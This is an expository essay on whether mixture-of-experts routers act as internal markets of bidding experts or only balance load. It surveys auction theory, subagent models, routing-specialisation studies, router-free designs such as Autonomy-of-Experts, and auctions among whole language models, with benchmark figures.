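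Although the auction is first-price, no hypothesis lowers its bids to make money, because each is a fixed program. If C earns 0.7 but promises only 0.6, another hypothesis can outbid it by promising 0.65 for the same option. Competition among a very large set of hypotheses therefore limits underbidding, which Chang and colleagues addressed with second-price auctions and clones. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the first-price format for simplicity and say that a second-price auction would work just as well.

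They present the criterion as a standard of rationality and leave open whether it can help build better real-world systems. The theory does not imply that a trained network contains such an auction.

### Committees and coalitions

Less formal accounts of subagents often describe bidding less precisely. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers committees in which every member can veto a change. Such a committee may refuse to swap A for B and also refuse to swap B for A. No single ranking of the options describes this behaviour, but nobody can drain the committee's resources through a series of trades, because it accepts only trades that leave no member worse off.

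In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued the other side, that subagents tend to merge into a single agent if they can make contracts with each other. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, a change would give the first committee member 10 and take 1 from the second, while in the other the roles are reversed. The members' vetoes block both changes. If the members agree in advance to accept both, each expects to gain 4.5, and the committee then behaves like a single agent that maximises the sum of its members' interests. Both essays reason about ideal agents, and their subagents have stakes and vetoes but don't bid.

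Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the members may remain distinct. In *Coalitional agency*, he starts from his earlier argument that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will grow more systematic until the AIs maximise something trivial. He then considers how AIs might prevent this by protecting the goals they already have. He is forecasting how future systems might work, not describing the inside of current ones. Critics object that a coalition is unstable, since its members could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. One answer is that the members could usually make a much better deal than following a random leader.

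### Shards and internal auctions

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, is meant to describe trained systems, both human brains and networks trained by reinforcement learning. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards built up and certain situations activate. Advocates speak of shards "bidding" for actions. A shard formed around sweets, for example, would favor plans predicted to lead to sweets. This is close to a goal-based bid, but the theory specifies no auction rule or price. Reward strengthens whichever shards contributed to the action, so a shard's influence changes without any payment.

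In *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo complains that shard theory's advocates are so eager to reject the picture of the mind as a rational maximiser that they skip the most interesting question of how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. A commenter in the same thread accepts the criticism but still considers shards an improvement on picturing the mind as either a rational maximiser or a bag of heuristics.

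Ngo has also sketched a toy model of a rational agent with subagents he calls traders. The traders bet on future sensory experience in a prediction market, bid in an auction for control of the agent's next few actions, and vote on which outcomes count as rewarding. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that bring reward, and they spend it on bids, votes and computation. Traders that do similar computations can merge to save money.

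Critics have found several ways in which such traders might cheat:

- A trader that controls the agent's actions could create chaos that only it can predict, then collect its winnings in the prediction market.
- A rich trader could vote to reward something it finds easy, and so stay rich.

In reply to the second objection, Ngo says that easy rewards would attract rival bidders and drive up the price of acting. He also suggests that each extra vote should add less influence than the last. But a trader that already has most of the money can keep outbidding its rivals. The critic sees no real remedy except to explore at random or to give money to other traders, which is roughly what the allowance does in the auction of hypotheses.

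Another objection is that the layout of a real network, and the resources needed to move information around it, might shape the internal mechanism so strongly that an ideal market is the wrong place to start. Ngo partly agrees, and wants to know how small markets combine into larger ones. He proposes his model for rational agents in general, and neither side offers measurements from a trained network.

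### What the models require of a bidder

In a full internal market, each bidder must set its own bid, gain or lose depending on what follows, and have more or less influence later as a result. If something else sets the bid, the bid need not contain any information from the bidder. A bidder with nothing to gain or lose has no incentive to bid well, and if results don't affect later influence, bad bidders continue to do as much harm as before.

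| Model | Sets its own bid | Gains or loses by what follows | Result changes later influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland's bucket brigade | No, a formula computes it from strength | Yes | Yes, through strength |
| Hayek | Yes | Yes | Yes, through wealth |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes | Yes | Only by learning to bid differently |
| Economy of Minds | No, the program fixes it on entry | Yes | Yes, through wealth |
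| Logical induction | Chooses its trades, but doesn't bid to act | Yes | Yes, through its budget |
| Auction of hypotheses | Yes, up to its wealth | Yes | Yes, through wealth |
| Wentworth's committee | No, it has a veto | Yes | No |
| Shard theory | Yes, in a loose sense | Unclear, since no shard pays | Yes, through reinforcement |
| Ngo's toy model | Yes | Yes | Yes, through wealth |

Holland's rules and the agents in Economy of Minds show that a system can work as a market even when a formula sets the bids, as long as money still flows according to results. Wentworth's committee, which has no bidding, is the only one of these systems in which results don't affect later influence.

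None of the conditions requires a bidder to be intelligent or to want anything. Hypothesis A always promises 0.9, regardless of its losses, but the auction still works because the program keeps an account for A and compares each reward with A's bid. An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer could therefore qualify if it produced its own bid and had an account that its results could increase or deplete.

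## The case that routing is only load allocation

A sceptic can describe a mixture-of-experts layer completely without mentioning bidders, accounts or gains. On this view, the router is a classifier that sorts tokens into groups. Each group gets its own set of weights, and balancing keeps the groups similar in size so that processors stay busy and every expert gets trained.

### The router as a classifier

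The simplest kind of router, as Li and colleagues describe it, uses only the token's vector at that layer. In the four-expert example at the start, the router's vectors for experts 1 and 2 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so expert 1 outranks expert 2 whenever the first entry of the token's vector is larger than the second. The boundary between the two experts is where those entries are equal. Every pair of experts has such a boundary, and together the boundaries divide the space of possible vectors into regions. The boundaries are fixed after training, so a token goes to the experts for its region regardless of what those experts did with earlier tokens.

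Each layer routes tokens separately, using its own router and experts. Earlier routing decisions still have some influence because the experts' outputs change the token's vector. Earlier attention layers also add information about the surrounding text to that vector, so the router can respond to much more than the word itself.

*Latent Prototype Routing* (Yang, 2025) treats routing as clustering, with the router's vector for each expert as the centre of a cluster. Some kinds of token are far more common than others, so clusters based on meaning have very uneven sizes. To even out the load, a router has to split the common clusters or merge the rare ones, which makes the experts somewhat less specialised. Yang's router made the load almost perfectly even in small versions of three well-known designs, but prediction error rose slightly in all three. In the one based on Qwen3, the Gini coefficient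 of the load (0 when all experts get an equal share, close to 1 when a few get nearly everything) fell from 0.71 to 0.06, while test loss rose from 3.666 to 3.685. The models were trained on only a billion tokens, so the losses are weak evidence about large models, but they fit the sceptic's claim that, beyond some point, balancing the load helps the hardware more than the model.

The sceptic can also explain why these models work so well. They seem to benefit from having more parameters for the same compute per token, and a router needs little compute to choose which parameters to use. In the 2,000 training runs by Li and colleagues, adding experts improved quality at every model size, even when the layer held 128 times as many expert parameters as it used for any one token. Dividing an ordinary layer into smaller weighted parts, without adding parameters, reduced quality.

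### From BASE to fixed tables

The early evidence fits this description. Lewis and colleagues list "preceding words" for each expert in BASE. These words come just before the word the model is about to predict, so they are the tokens the layer is processing. One expert mostly received possessives such as "his" and "their", another received numbers, and another received "said", "says" and "means". BASE was therefore routing tokens largely by what the tokens were. Lewis and colleagues remarked that such superficial signals might motivate even simpler techniques.

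Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a fixed table that assigns each vocabulary entry to an expert before training begins. The expert still processes the token's full vector, context included, but the choice of expert depends only on the token's identity. For the balanced version of the table, they went through the vocabulary from the most frequent token to the least and assigned each one to the expert with the lightest load so far.

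If learned choice is what makes experts useful, such a table should do badly. Roller and colleagues tested it on Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in a single layer. The vocabulary had 8,008 entries, so each expert had about 125 of them on average. They compared it with Switch, which has a learned router:

| How the layer picks an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No choice, one ordinary layer | 24.90 |
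| Learned router (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Fixed table, balanced | 23.16 |
| Fixed table, random | 23.22 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The fixed table beat the learned router. Choosing experts by a token's position in the text, which carries almost no information about the word, did slightly worse than using no experts, so extra parameters help only if the rule groups tokens consistently. But the groups don't need to make sense to a person. Sending similar tokens to the same expert did worse than assigning tokens at random, possibly because similar tokens need fine distinctions and do better with separate weights. Uneven cluster sizes may also have contributed.

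A fixed routing table can outperform a learned router partly because the table never changes, while a learned router keeps moving tokens between experts that are still learning to handle them.

Learned routers do sometimes beat fixed ones. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the better-tuned of two Switch models reached 23.00 and the fixed table 23.21 (lower is better). Clark and colleagues' Sinkhorn routers also beat a fixed rule. But even in the five-layer test, the fixed table achieved about nine-tenths of the learned router's improvement over the ordinary model without using anything like a market.

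Evidence on topics supported the same conclusion. In a 2024 paper, Mixtral's developers counted how often the open model's experts received text from different parts of the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and web pages. According to *RouterInterp*, they found little variation between the parts and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

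### Unrelated features in one expert

*RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral test on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, it divides that part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means the part is as common among the expert's tokens as in the whole sample. Most ratios were close to 1, whereas most would be near 0 and a few very high if each part had its own experts. A few experts did receive far more tokens from code or scientific papers than this average.

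*RouterInterp* then looks for finer patterns with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For every expert, the paper takes the 20 features that most strongly favour its selection. It describes each feature in words and groups similar descriptions into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single specialism would have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

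Features drawn at random would cover about 16.6 clusters if the clusters were equal in size. The experts cover fewer, so they have some coherence. But random features would cover fewer clusters if the sizes were unequal, which would bring them closer to the experts, so the experts may be less coherent than this comparison implies.

The paper calls this superposed specialisation and gives two reasons to expect it. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, a small batch contains text on only a few topics, so a balancing rule that spreads the batch over all the experts must split each topic among many of them. The feature test cannot check whether topics are split this way, because it assigns each feature to at most one expert.

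None of this means routing ignores context. *RouterInterp* also measures how well different kinds of information predict which experts run. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| Information used | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
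| The token and the one before it | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Features of the token's vector | 0.740 | 0.730 |

In gpt-oss-20b, the features of a token's vector predict the router's choice of experts much better than the token's identity does. A fixed table assigning tokens to experts would therefore miss most of what this router does. This is consistent with the sceptic's claim that the router classifies vectors, but not with the stronger claim that it merely sorts words.

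The router's behavior is harder to describe in ordinary language. When a language model used the paper's written descriptions to judge whether an expert would run, it scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Always answering yes would score 0.26. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34.

### The standing committee

If experts don't divide the work by topic, the same few might do most of it on every topic. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report such a group, which they call a standing committee, in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, the humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model runs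 per token.

They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains shared nearly all their top experts. Random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average and score about 0.07. A committee is the group of experts that rank consistently high in nearly every domain. In the layers that Wang and colleagues highlight, two to five experts held 30% to 70.5% of the total weight.

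They also looked at which tokens the committees handled. Words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, while technical terms were scattered over many experts. They infer that committees provide grammar and the framework of reasoning, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. This part is a case study of selected tokens, not a measurement over all text.

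The main result may have a simpler explanation. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few characters in every subject. If the prompts in this study did, the router was classifying nearly the same token each time, and the overlap is weak evidence of how it handles the rest of the text. The repeated ending would also explain how a few experts could dominate in models trained to spread their load, since the load can be even across all tokens but very uneven at one position.

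The paper's own check on other text supports this doubt. It repeats the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again finds small committees, which it presents as confirmation. But although the committees are stable across exam subjects, most of their members are different on web text. In the 14 layers listed, the web-text committees have 28 places in total, and only eight go to experts that are also on the exam committee for the same layer.

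Wang and colleagues also cite a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.95 for the weights as evidence of concentration, but most of that value follows from how few experts are selected. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of its 128 experts for each token, scored 0.95. If those eight shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would still be 1 − 8/128, or 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger pools of experts increase the dominance of a few, but with the number selected held fixed, the same formula gives a higher value for a larger pool even when the weights are equal.

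To test whether committees matter, they blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time:

| Blocked committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The committees are clearly important for answering these questions, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically block other, equally busy experts for comparison. With layer 26 blocked, the model answered only about one in 20 questions correctly, far below the one in four expected from guessing. That looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of reasoning ability.

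They conclude that balancing may work against a natural tendency towards a central core, and they recommend designs that support such a core. Li and colleagues tested a similar design by adding an expert that runs on every token, while holding the total computation per token constant. In every setting they tried, the added expert either made no difference or lowered quality.

### Specialisation by language and subject

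Other studies find experts that favour a domain, including two from 2026 that *RouterInterp* discusses. Lasby and colleagues removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its quality on a specific task such as writing code. Bandarkar and colleagues found that some multilingual models have experts that run mostly on particular languages. *The Illusion of Specialization* cites a 2025 study by Olson and colleagues, whose models included DeepSeek-R1, as finding that routing matches human categories of meaning only weakly, though even a weak match is evidence against routing that depends on the word alone.

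The clearest test of whether domains matter comes from the eight-language testbed of Falke and colleagues. Each of their small models had 32 experts and ran four per token, so the experts could form eight groups of four, one for each language. The researchers used these groups to build a reference router. They trained a separate classifier to predict each token's language, and tokens that it identified correctly and confidently could go only to that language's four experts. The learned router could send the remaining tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, to any expert.

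The reference router worked best when it assigned about half of the tokens by language, with a lower prediction error than every learned method tested. Assigning all tokens by language did worse than letting the router learn every assignment. So experts benefit from having their own domain, but only for tokens specific to it.

This is a problem for anyone who says that routing is *only* load allocation. If an even load were all that mattered, every even assignment would do equally well. The sceptic can reply that routing is still just sorting, even when it sorts well, and that a warehouse also runs better when similar goods share a shelf. This reply is reasonable, but it means that routing matches tokens with suitable weights as well as spreading the work, which is more than load allocation.

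To measure how far learned routers specialise, Falke and colleagues define routing purity. For each expert, they find the language that supplies most of its tokens and take that language's share, then average the shares over all experts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}$$

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and fᵢᵈ is the part of that share in language d. Both cover only the tokens that identify a language. Purity and evenness of load together tracked prediction error closely.

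The languages also use different scripts, so a router could reach high purity by sorting on token identity alone. A Thai token, for example, is recognisable as Thai without any context. The testbed is evidence that grouping by domain helps, but not that a router distinguishes domains by anything more than their characters.

### How the studies reach opposite conclusions

Some of the disagreement comes from how specialization is measured. Suppose code makes up 10% of all text and 30% of one expert's tokens. Code is three times as common among that expert's tokens as in the text overall, so the expert will look like a code specialist in a study of code. But 70% of its tokens are something else, so it will look like a mixture in a study of everything it processes. *RouterInterp* makes this point about the experts linked to code and particular languages. Those results show that an expert helps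 process a domain, but they don't rule out that it processes others too.

Measures that average over a domain can instead miss specialization. Most text on any subject contains the same common words, so two subjects can have similar averages even if a router sends their technical terms to different experts.

Token identity predicts routing almost twice as well in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters, as in gpt-oss-20b. The two models differ in training data and number of experts as well as size, so this gap doesn't show that larger models rely less on the word itself. *RouterInterp* cites work in which using many more experts made each one easier to interpret. This is plausible because when there are more experts than distinct topics, no expert has to combine unrelated topics.

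In gpt-oss-20b, token identity alone predicts routing with a score of 0.47 at layer 4, 0.30 at layer 12 and 0.37 at layer 20. Early in the network, a token's vector has taken in less of its context, so a classifier has little information beyond the token's identity. Routing will therefore look more like a lookup table in a study of early layers than in one of middle layers.

The balancing scope, the set of tokens over which a method evens out the load, can determine whether experts can specialise by domain. The testbed has 32 experts and runs four per token. If the load must be even within a sequence that is entirely in German, the four German experts can take only an eighth of the selections, and the other 28 experts must take the rest. If the load must be even only across eight sequences, one in each language, the German experts can take every selection for the German sequence. If the other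 languages' experts do the same, all 32 experts specialise and carry the same load.

Lewis and colleagues anticipated the problem in BASE, where they shuffled tokens between processors before each auction because tokens from the same text are so alike. Many later systems took fewer precautions. Falke and colleagues note that public training software often balances the tokens on each device separately, and in large training runs a device may hold only one sequence at a time. This strengthens the second argument for superposed specialisation, because balancing one sequence at a time would force tokens on the same topic onto different experts. Balancing over a whole OLMoE batch would not, since its 4 million or so tokens are enough to cover many topics.

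Falke and colleagues tested the effect of scope in models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. They applied the same balancing penalty over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. The load was about equally even in all three cases, but prediction error was lower with a larger scope. The improvement was greatest on specialised text such as mathematics and scientific papers, which suggests that the experts had become better at particular subjects. In the small models, capping each expert's load and skipping the overflow limited specialisation even when the balancing method would have allowed it.

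A finding that experts don't specialize by topic may therefore reflect the training software more than a general property of mixture-of-experts models. Studies of finished models rarely vary the scope, because that requires retraining the model.

### Specialists without bids

Even perfect specialisation by topic would not make an expert a bidder. The reference router creates German and Thai specialists by blocking all other experts for the relevant tokens, and the specialists do not influence that assignment. Roller and colleagues' table likewise assigns every expert a fixed set of tokens before training begins.

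Routing by token identity is also compatible with a market. A rule in Holland's bucket brigade can respond to a pattern as superficial as a single word, yet it still pays and earns. An expert that handled only words like "billion" and "tonnes" could in principle be a bidder too. Measures of specialisation record which tokens an expert receives, but not where the routing scores come from or whether the expert has anything to gain.

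## Who makes the bid: the router, the token or the expert

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, such as the one in *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025), the router computes each expert's score from its vector for that expert, not from the expert's own network. If an engineer swapped two experts' networks and left the router unchanged, every score would stay the same, so tokens sent to either expert would reach the wrong network.

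A defender of the market view can answer that this vector is the expert's own bidding policy, and that what matters is how well it reflects what the expert can do. The primitives of Chang and colleagues also have a bidding policy separate from the transformation they carry out, and swapping two transformations would likewise leave the next bids unchanged.

The router's score for an expert should track the expert's usefulness to some degree, because training adjusts the expert's vector according to its past outputs. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in four trained models, including OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. For a given token, they compared the router's selection with other sets of experts that needed the same amount of computation, scoring each set by the probability the model then gave to the next token of a verified solution. The router's scores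 agreed well with usefulness on tokens where the model was confident. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the scores carried no information about which set was better, although better sets consistently existed. Yoon and colleagues trace this to training, where the prediction error reflects only the experts that ran.

### Expert choice reads the same table by column

Expert-choice routing sounds as if it hands the decision to the experts. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, introduced it, and it works as follows:

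1. The router scores every token against every expert, as before.
2. The program gives each expert a fixed number of places, c = kN/E, where N is the number of tokens, E the number of experts and k the average number of experts per token.
3. For each expert, it picks the c tokens with the highest scores.
4. Each token's output is the weighted sum over whichever experts picked it.

The four tokens and two experts from the BASE example show the difference. With k = 1, each expert has two places.

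| | Score for A | Score for B | Token choice | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | A | A |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A | A and B |
| Token 3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | A | B |
| Token 4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | A | neither |

Expert choice takes the two highest numbers in each column, but the router still produces those numbers. The load is now even across experts, but token 2 gets two experts and token 4 gets none. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that such uneven coverage is common under this rule.

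In one way, expert choice resembles an auction of tokens less than token choice does, because the experts don't compete for tokens. Experts A and B can both take token 2. The tokens compete for places, because each expert has only two.

An expert's supposed preferences also depend on how the program scales the table. Many routers first apply a softmax to each token's scores, which keeps the order of the experts for each token but can change the order of the tokens for each expert. In the example, B's softmax values for tokens 1 to 4 are 0.35, 0.43, 0.46 and 0.49, so B would now get tokens 3 and 4, even though the expert itself has not changed.

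Zhou and colleagues' models converged more than twice as fast in training as Switch and GShard, a design that sends each token to two experts, when given the same computing resources. They also scored higher after fine-tuning on 11 selected language-understanding tasks with the same amount of computation. They beat an ordinary T5 model on seven of the 11 tasks while using fewer active parameters.

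Like BASE, expert choice leaks information from future tokens. If token 3's score for A were 0.85 instead of 0.7, token 2 would lose its place at A and go only to B.

One solution is to use expert choice only where the whole text is available. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of T5 that uses expert choice in the encoder, which reads the complete input, and token choice in the decoder, which writes the output. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert choice to models that refine a whole stretch of text in repeated passes. Every position in such a model can already use information from every other, so the routing can't leak future tokens. To use expert choice, a model that writes from left to right would need cut-offs fixed in advance, much as DeepSeek fixes its biases from earlier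 batches.

### Autonomy-of-Experts: the expert starts before it is selected

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, remove the router. Their argument is that a router has to predict which expert will do well without ever seeing the expert at work. In their design, expert i computes

$$E_i(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(x\, W^i_{\text{down}} W^i_{\text{up}}) \odot (x\, W^i_p)\big)\, W^i_o$$

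The W's are the expert's own weight matrices, SiLU is a fixed function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Selection happens partway through:

1. Every expert multiplies the token's vector by its own matrix W_down, which gives a much shorter vector.
2. The program computes the norm, or length, of each short vector. The norm of (3, 4), for example, is 5.
3. The k experts with the largest norms finish the computation from their short vectors, and the rest stop.
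4. A softmax of the k winning norms gives the gate weights.

Swapping two experts' networks would now swap their scores too, so the score does come from the expert.

The idea came from an experiment on two trained models, Mixtral 8×7B and Phi-3.5-MoE. Lv and colleagues removed the routers, ran every expert up to one of five chosen points, and then continued running only the experts with the largest norms. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

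| How the model picks experts | Mixtral, MMLU | Mixtral, ARC-Challenge | Phi-3.5, MMLU | Phi-3.5, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own router | 70.4% | 62.1% | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| Norms, best point | 66.7% | 58.8% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| Norms, worst point | 61.7% | 50.4% | 27.9% | 28.8% |

Lv and colleagues conclude that experts "know" what they can handle. The Mixtral results fit this conclusion, but the comparison did not test randomly chosen experts, so Mixtral's experts may be similar enough that a poor choice does little harm. Phi-3.5 loses most of its ability when its experts are selected the same way. The best point at which to measure an expert's activations also varies between models and tests, which is why they trained new models with one point designated from the start.

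The main comparison used models with 732 million parameters, eight experts per layer and two active per token. All versions below include a balancing penalty.

| Design | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Thousand tokens per second per GPU | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 43.68% | 51.4 | 50.6 GB |
| No router, short vector of 64 entries | 44.12% | 49.8 | 59.4 GB |
| No router, 256 entries | 44.46% | 48.0 | 57.3 GB |
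| No router, 512 entries | 44.08% | 46.1 | 55.9 GB |

Every version without a router had a higher average accuracy than every version with one, including a version whose router was enlarged to match the number of parameters used for selection. But these gains are weak evidence, because nearly three-quarters of the 256-entry version's lead comes from Winogrande and SST-2, two tasks where guessing scores about 50% and both models scored between 51% and 55%. The 256-entry version's lower training loss is better evidence. Lv and colleagues report that the design also did better at 4 billion parameters.

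Their headline figure of 97% of the router's speed is for the 64-entry version, whose training loss was about the same as the router's. The 256-entry version ran at 93% and used 13% more memory. This overhead would be harder to limit in a model like DeepSeek-V3, because all 256 experts in a layer would have to start work on every token.

### CompeteSMoE: the router learns to predict the winner

*CompeteSMoE* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024) goes further and runs every expert in full. It scores each expert by the norm of its final output, and the highest-scoring experts win. Running every expert defeats the purpose of a sparse layer, so the method does this on only a small share of training steps, typically 5% in each layer. On those steps, it also trains an ordinary router to predict the gate weights that the competition produces. That router chooses the experts on all other steps and in the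 finished model.

In models with eight expert layers and 36 million parameters in total, the method lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 34.1 to 31.3 in a Switch design and from 34.7 to 34.2 in a GLaM design. It also beat three other training methods on every text collection tested. But Pham and colleagues left the balancing penalty out of all the models to isolate routing quality, so the baselines lacked a standard part of their training. They also ran each comparison at this size only once.

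The paper supports the method with a theorem that its estimates approach the truth at a rate of 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of examples. The theorem assumes that the data come from a model that selects experts by the size of their outputs. It therefore shows that training can recover such a model, but it doesn't show that output size is the right basis for selection.

In *CompeteSMoE*, an improved version of the study, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) keep the competition and object that in standard routing the experts that do the computing don't directly contribute to the routing. The same objection applies to the finished 2024 model, where the experts also compute nothing before selection. The router learned to score the experts from their outputs during training, but the experts no longer produce the scores. *Dynamic Mixture-of-Experts for Visual Autoregressive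 Model* (2025) likewise trains a router to predict the norm of each expert's output, in a model that generates images.

### Is a large activation an estimate of worth?

One argument for the norm is that an expert's first matrix works somewhat like a set of stored patterns, so a large response suggests that the token matches something the expert has learned. In Autonomy-of-Experts, the norm also sets the gate weight, so training adjusts the norm according to how much the expert helps, just as it adjusts a router's vectors.

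But the norm's scale is arbitrary. Doubling every entry of an expert's W_down and halving every entry of its W_up leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, so the expert's output for any token stays the same. Its norm doubles, though, and it will win far more tokens. Lv and colleagues consider this kind of danger and call such experts "egoistic", but they found that norms within a layer settled at similar levels during training, even without a balancing penalty. That makes the experts' scores comparable in size, but it doesn't show that an expert with a larger norm is more useful.

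CompeteSMoE avoids the problem of units, since doubling an expert's output norm means doubling its output. But the norm ignores direction, so the score measures how much an expert would change the result without measuring whether the change is an improvement. For example, outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both score 5, although they push the prediction in opposite directions and at most one of them is likely to help.

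Other designs use quantities closer to an expert's worth. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) mentions an image model in which each expert's marginal contribution determines how much it participates. The bids in Vyas's MoB include the expert's prediction error, but computing that error requires the right answer, which a model doesn't have once it is in use. Researchers could test the norm directly by applying the method of Yoon and colleagues to a model without a router and checking whether sets of experts with larger norms give better predictions for the same token.

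### Auctions among whole language models

A whole language model, unlike an expert in a layer, can read a task and state how likely it is to succeed. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built an auction on such statements. A planning model splits a problem into steps, and each candidate model gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can carry out a step. The program corrects this number using the model's record on similar tasks, then computes the bid

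$$b = \hat{p}^{\,\gamma} - \beta C$$

Here p̂ is the corrected confidence, C is the model's cost and slowness on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much C matters. The exponent γ is at most 1, and lower values make differences between high confidences count for less. The highest bid wins the step.

The correction is necessary because the models' raw confidence estimates are often wrong. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, calculated by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and giving larger groups more weight. The error was 0.36 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for a version of Grok 4.1, and all six models tested tended to be overconfident. After correction, Grok's error fell to 0.02. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

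Overconfidence would not matter if all bidders exaggerated equally, since their order would stay the same. It matters when they differ. If one model claims 95% and succeeds 60% of the time, while another claims 85% and succeeds 80% of the time, the worse model wins. The effect on accuracy was considerable:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
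|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA, questions about scientific papers | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision, mathematics with images | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With raw confidence as the bid, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five tests. But on MuSiQue, a test of questions that take several steps, raw bids raised the score from 44.1 to 51.4, and correcting them raised it to 54.3.

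Some of the gains from the corrected auction have other causes. The improvement on AIME is about one problem out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps already brought the score to 70.0%. The final score of 71.9% also seems to include feedback from the correct answers during the test. Without that feedback, the score was 70.7%, so the auction itself would add only 0.7 points. SPIQA is better evidence because the benchmark supplies the steps and the two models have different strengths, one in finding the relevant material and the other in reasoning about it.

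The correction also makes the auction more like a router. If a model's stated confidence contained no information, the best correction would replace it with the model's average success rate on similar tasks, which a router could learn without a bid from the model. The bidder contributes information of its own only to the extent that its stated confidence separates the tasks it will solve from similar tasks it won't.

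### Plans as bids

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters bid for a task by each writing a short plan. The program estimates a plan's cost from its length and the model's price. It estimates the plan's value from the entropy of its wording, which measures unpredictability, and from scores of 0 to 5 that all four models give it, including the one that wrote it. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Models cheaper than the provisional winner can then revise their plans after seeing winning and losing plans from earlier auctions.

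Choosing the right model matters most on hard tasks. On search tasks that take a person up to six seconds, the smallest model did 87% as well as the largest, but on those that take between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it did only 25% as well. The overall results on search and coding were:

| Method | Search tasks solved | Price per million tokens | Coding tasks solved | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
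| Largest model alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| TensorOpera Router, which reads only the task | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Auction, first plans only | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Auction with revised plans | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

The first plans account for most of the improvement, so a plan seems to contain information about a model's chances of success that the task description doesn't. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing final results, not from comparing each plan's score with that plan's outcome. The gain on the hardest search tasks is also less impressive than it looks, because the percentages fit a set of 32 tasks, where the rise from 12.5% to 15.6% with first plans would be one more solved task.

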